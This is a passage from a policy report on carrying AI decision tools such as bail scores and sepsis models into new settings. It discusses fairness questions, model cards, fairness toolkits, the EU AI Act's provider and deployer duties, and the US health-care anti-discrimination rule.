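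Next, the court would check whether the tool's assumptions hold locally. Selbst and colleagues advise assuming that any ready-made algorithm, even one labeled "fairness-aware", may need changes or may not work at all. For instance, they ask whether missing a hearing is really a sign of poverty. If the first county sends reminders and pays bus fares, the people who still miss hearings there will differ from those who do so in a county that offers neither.

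Finally, the court would ask whether the analysis covers the right decision and the people who make it. The fairness criterion should apply to the decision to detain or release someone, and the tool's data should record the outcome it claims to predict. A tool that claims to predict new crimes but was trained on arrest data would fail the second requirement.

This order lets a court stop before it has spent much money. Selbst and colleagues allow designers to proceed with a technical solution as long as they publish their findings on all five questions as limitations. But the questions have no pass mark, so a court that already wants the tool could answer all of them favourably. Asking the local public defender's office to answer them separately would make that harder.

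*Qualitative Analysis for Human Centered AI* by Papakyriakopoulos, Watkins and colleagues (2021) recommends interviews and other qualitative research to answer such questions. One example is Uber's facial verification, which wrongly deactivated the accounts of transgender drivers. Academic researchers discovered this after the launch, along with the fact that drivers sometimes had to pull over in dangerous traffic to take the required photograph. Interviews before the launch might have revealed both problems. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they give no concrete directions for fitting this research into a development project.

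### Designing for people as well as software

John Law developed the idea of heterogeneous engineering, which means planning for people and machines together, in a study of Portuguese expansion. Selbst and colleagues apply it to AI by asking designers to consider local incentives, habits of decision-making and regulations from the start. They add that this does not mean designers can engineer human decisions. Law warned that the parts of such a system are always liable to shift or move away, as when a phone company upgrades its network or a hurricane cuts off the power.

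A developer could follow Selbst and colleagues' advice to include at least one social element by designing the court's score together with a limit on overrides. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 300 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow all of these recommendations, and court rules let them detain no more than 5 percent of the other 700 in either group. The gap between the groups' detention rates would be largest if judges detained 35 more people in one group and none in the other, so it could not exceed 3.5 percentage points. This limit applies to actual detentions, and any court that adopts the rule can check from its own records whether judges are following it. However, the rule would also prevent judges from detaining more people when they have good reasons to do so.

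Duke's introduction of Sepsis Watch is a fuller example, because the hospital planned the nurse's role and the phone call to the doctor along with the software. The nurses still had to add steps that nobody had planned.

The advice to include one social element does not help designers choose which one. A plan for the Thai eye clinics could have followed this advice by including the referral rule but not the dim rooms or the slow internet connections. Nurses would still have struggled to take usable photographs.

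### What a model card can carry

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its intended uses, test results and known limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Selbst and colleagues list model cards as one of several ways developers can record a tool's script, meaning the users and surroundings the developers had in mind. A purchaser can then compare the script with its own setting.

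A model card for Epic's first sepsis model could have stated how the developers defined sepsis and that the inputs included antibiotics. A hospital that read this would have had good reason to distrust the published AUROC, but could not have worked out how much lower the figure would be on its own patients.

A card also omits any dependency that its author has not noticed. The developers of the Toronto kidney model learned that it depended on JPEG files only after the hospital's images began to arrive as PNGs.

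A model card may also reassure people too much. Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "rhetorical closure" from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker to describe cases where the people involved declare a problem solved and move on, whether or not it is. Selbst and colleagues worry that designers will assume a system is fair because it contains a mathematical definition of fairness. A purchasing committee could make the same mistake with a detailed model card.

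US regulators have made a form of model card compulsory. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers must provide detailed information about any predictive tool they supply as part of certified health record software. ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, now wants to abolish this requirement. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and "fully remove" the model card requirements from another. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026.

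According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is a serious one, since producing a document nobody uses wastes effort. But a lack of demonstrated benefit is weaker than evidence that hospitals don't read the cards or that reading them makes no difference.

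Clinical utility may also be the wrong test for a model card, because the card's most important reader is probably the person who decides whether to buy or test the model, not the nurse who receives its alerts. A regulator could give cards to some purchasing committees but not others, then compare which models they rejected and how carefully they tested the rest. Without such evidence, the main argument for model cards is the plausible idea that purchasers choose better when they know what a model was built for.

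### Fairness toolkits in practice

Unlike a document, a fairness toolkit such as AIF360 is software that a developer can run on a model. Buyl and De Bie cite research that found these toolkits a good way to learn about fairness. In research from 2021, practitioners found them hard to adapt. Newer versions may be easier to use, but some of the difficulties do not come from the software.

Almost all fairness methods require data on which group each person belongs to. Practitioners report that people are often reluctant to disclose this, most often because they do not trust that it will benefit them. Companies have also said that they can use their tools only on biases they have already anticipated, and one technology worker said that a company finds out about fairness problems when "someone raises hell online".

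A toolkit's results can also be reassuring only because its user chose the wrong groups. Suppose a hiring model assesses 100 people in each of four groups.

| | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Women selected | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The model satisfies demographic parity by sex and by skin tone, yet it selects darker-skinned women less than half as often as lighter-skinned women. Checking every combination of characteristics would reveal this, but each added characteristic divides the data into smaller groups, until real differences can't be distinguished from chance.

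A fairness toolkit does the calculations but leaves the user to choose the groups, the fairness measure and the outcome. A developer who moves a model from hiring to lending can reuse the code but has to make these choices again.

### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act gives legal force to some of these ideas. It divides responsibility between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The main duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many tools for hiring, credit, policing and the courts, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

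| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use training and test data suited to the intended setting | Ensure that input data are relevant and representative, where the deployer controls them |
| Instructions | State the intended purpose, accuracy and known limits | Use the system as the instructions describe |
| Oversight | Describe the measures for human oversight | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
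| Operation | State what maintenance the system needs | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents |

#### Data and the intended setting

Article 10(4) comes closest to a rule about portability. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends people to use the system, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Under the legal definition on Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* page, the provider determines this purpose, including the context and conditions of use, through its instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

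A company that advertises a sepsis model for every hospital in Europe takes on a broader duty than one that limits its model to large urban hospitals. The narrower description gives a rural hospital a clear warning, but it may leave that hospital without a product it can use.

The Act's introductory text adds an incentive to use local data. According to the passage quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* page, regulators should presume that a provider meets the relevant data requirement if it trained and tested the system on data that reflect the intended setting. Separate requirements for accuracy and robustness still apply, and they are needed because local data do not guarantee good performance. The Toronto kidney model came from the hospital that planned to use it and still failed its first silent trial.

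#### Instructions and deployers' duties

Article 13 requires providers to supply something like a model card. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe changes to the system that the provider planned in advance, which could matter for products that each hospital tunes on its own patients' data. Providers must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so a deployer may receive one overall figure that hides a large gap between groups.

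If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists a duty to tell people when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

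Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to measure a system's accuracy on their own cases before relying on it. They must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the amount of local testing depends largely on what the provider writes in those instructions. A provider could help by specifying a silent trial, the number of cases it should include and the result that should stop the launch.

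#### When the rules apply

None of these three articles applied to high-risk systems yet in late 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the date they start to apply at December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Systems on the market or in service before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption depends on changes in design, so a private clinic's old system could apparently stay exempt even if the clinic's patients, staff and records had all changed.

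One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on providers' quality management, had appeared by then. The others were still in development.

### An American duty to look for discrimination

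American law places a narrower duty on organisations that provide health care. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) extended this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, but only when they support clinical decisions. A model that predicts missed appointments so that a clinic can double-book them would probably fall outside the rule.

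Since May 1, 2025, organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A hospital has these duties even if it bought the tool from someone else. But a search for such inputs could miss the chest X-ray models that Yang and colleagues studied, which can infer a patient's age, sex or race from the image alone.

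It is unclear how strictly the government will enforce the duty. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* mentions changed priorities, a reorganised department and the removal of online guidance. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that its other provisions remained in force.

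### Paperwork, cost and secrecy

Organisations may complete all these documents without finding out whether a model works. The European rules partly prevent this, because a provider has to test a system before it can state the system's accuracy. However, the provider chooses where to run those tests, and a model could perform badly on a deployer's patients even if the deployer follows every instruction. The American duty to look for discrimination has a similar gap, since a hospital could list its tools and their inputs without comparing error rates between groups. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking for local test results from deployers with enough cases to run a test.

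Such a requirement would add to the burden on small organisations, which some critics already consider too heavy. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The amendments did make some concessions. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to support the development of that knowledge, and some of the Act's allowances for small companies now extend to somewhat larger ones.

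The objection is strongest for record-keeping and reporting, which take time even when a model works well. It is weaker for human oversight, because a sepsis model will do a clinic's patients little good if nobody there has the time and authority to respond to it, whether or not the law requires oversight. Small deployers could share testing and monitoring through a regional health authority or a larger hospital, but each clinic would still need its own staff to act on the model's output.

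Deployers also depend on what vendors will tell them. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces part of the Act, shows that the Act's rules on sharing information along the supply chain still protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A vendor has a legitimate interest in keeping its source code from competitors, but a hospital seldom needs the code. It needs to know how the developers defined the outcome, which inputs the model uses, how it performed for different groups and where it has failed.

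Deployers may also be unable to get the data for their own fairness checks. European law used to give only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The 2026 amendments extended that basis to deployers, but only in exceptional cases, when the processing is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A hospital can now check for some gaps that a vendor has not reported, if it has the records and can run the model on them.

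Some health systems in UPMC's survey could not easily do that with AI built into a supplier's platform. Before signing the contract, a purchaser can insist on a silent trial, access to the stored scores and notice of any change to the model. A large hospital group may be able to get these terms, but a single rural hospital has much less bargaining power. Public purchasers or regulators could therefore make these terms standard.
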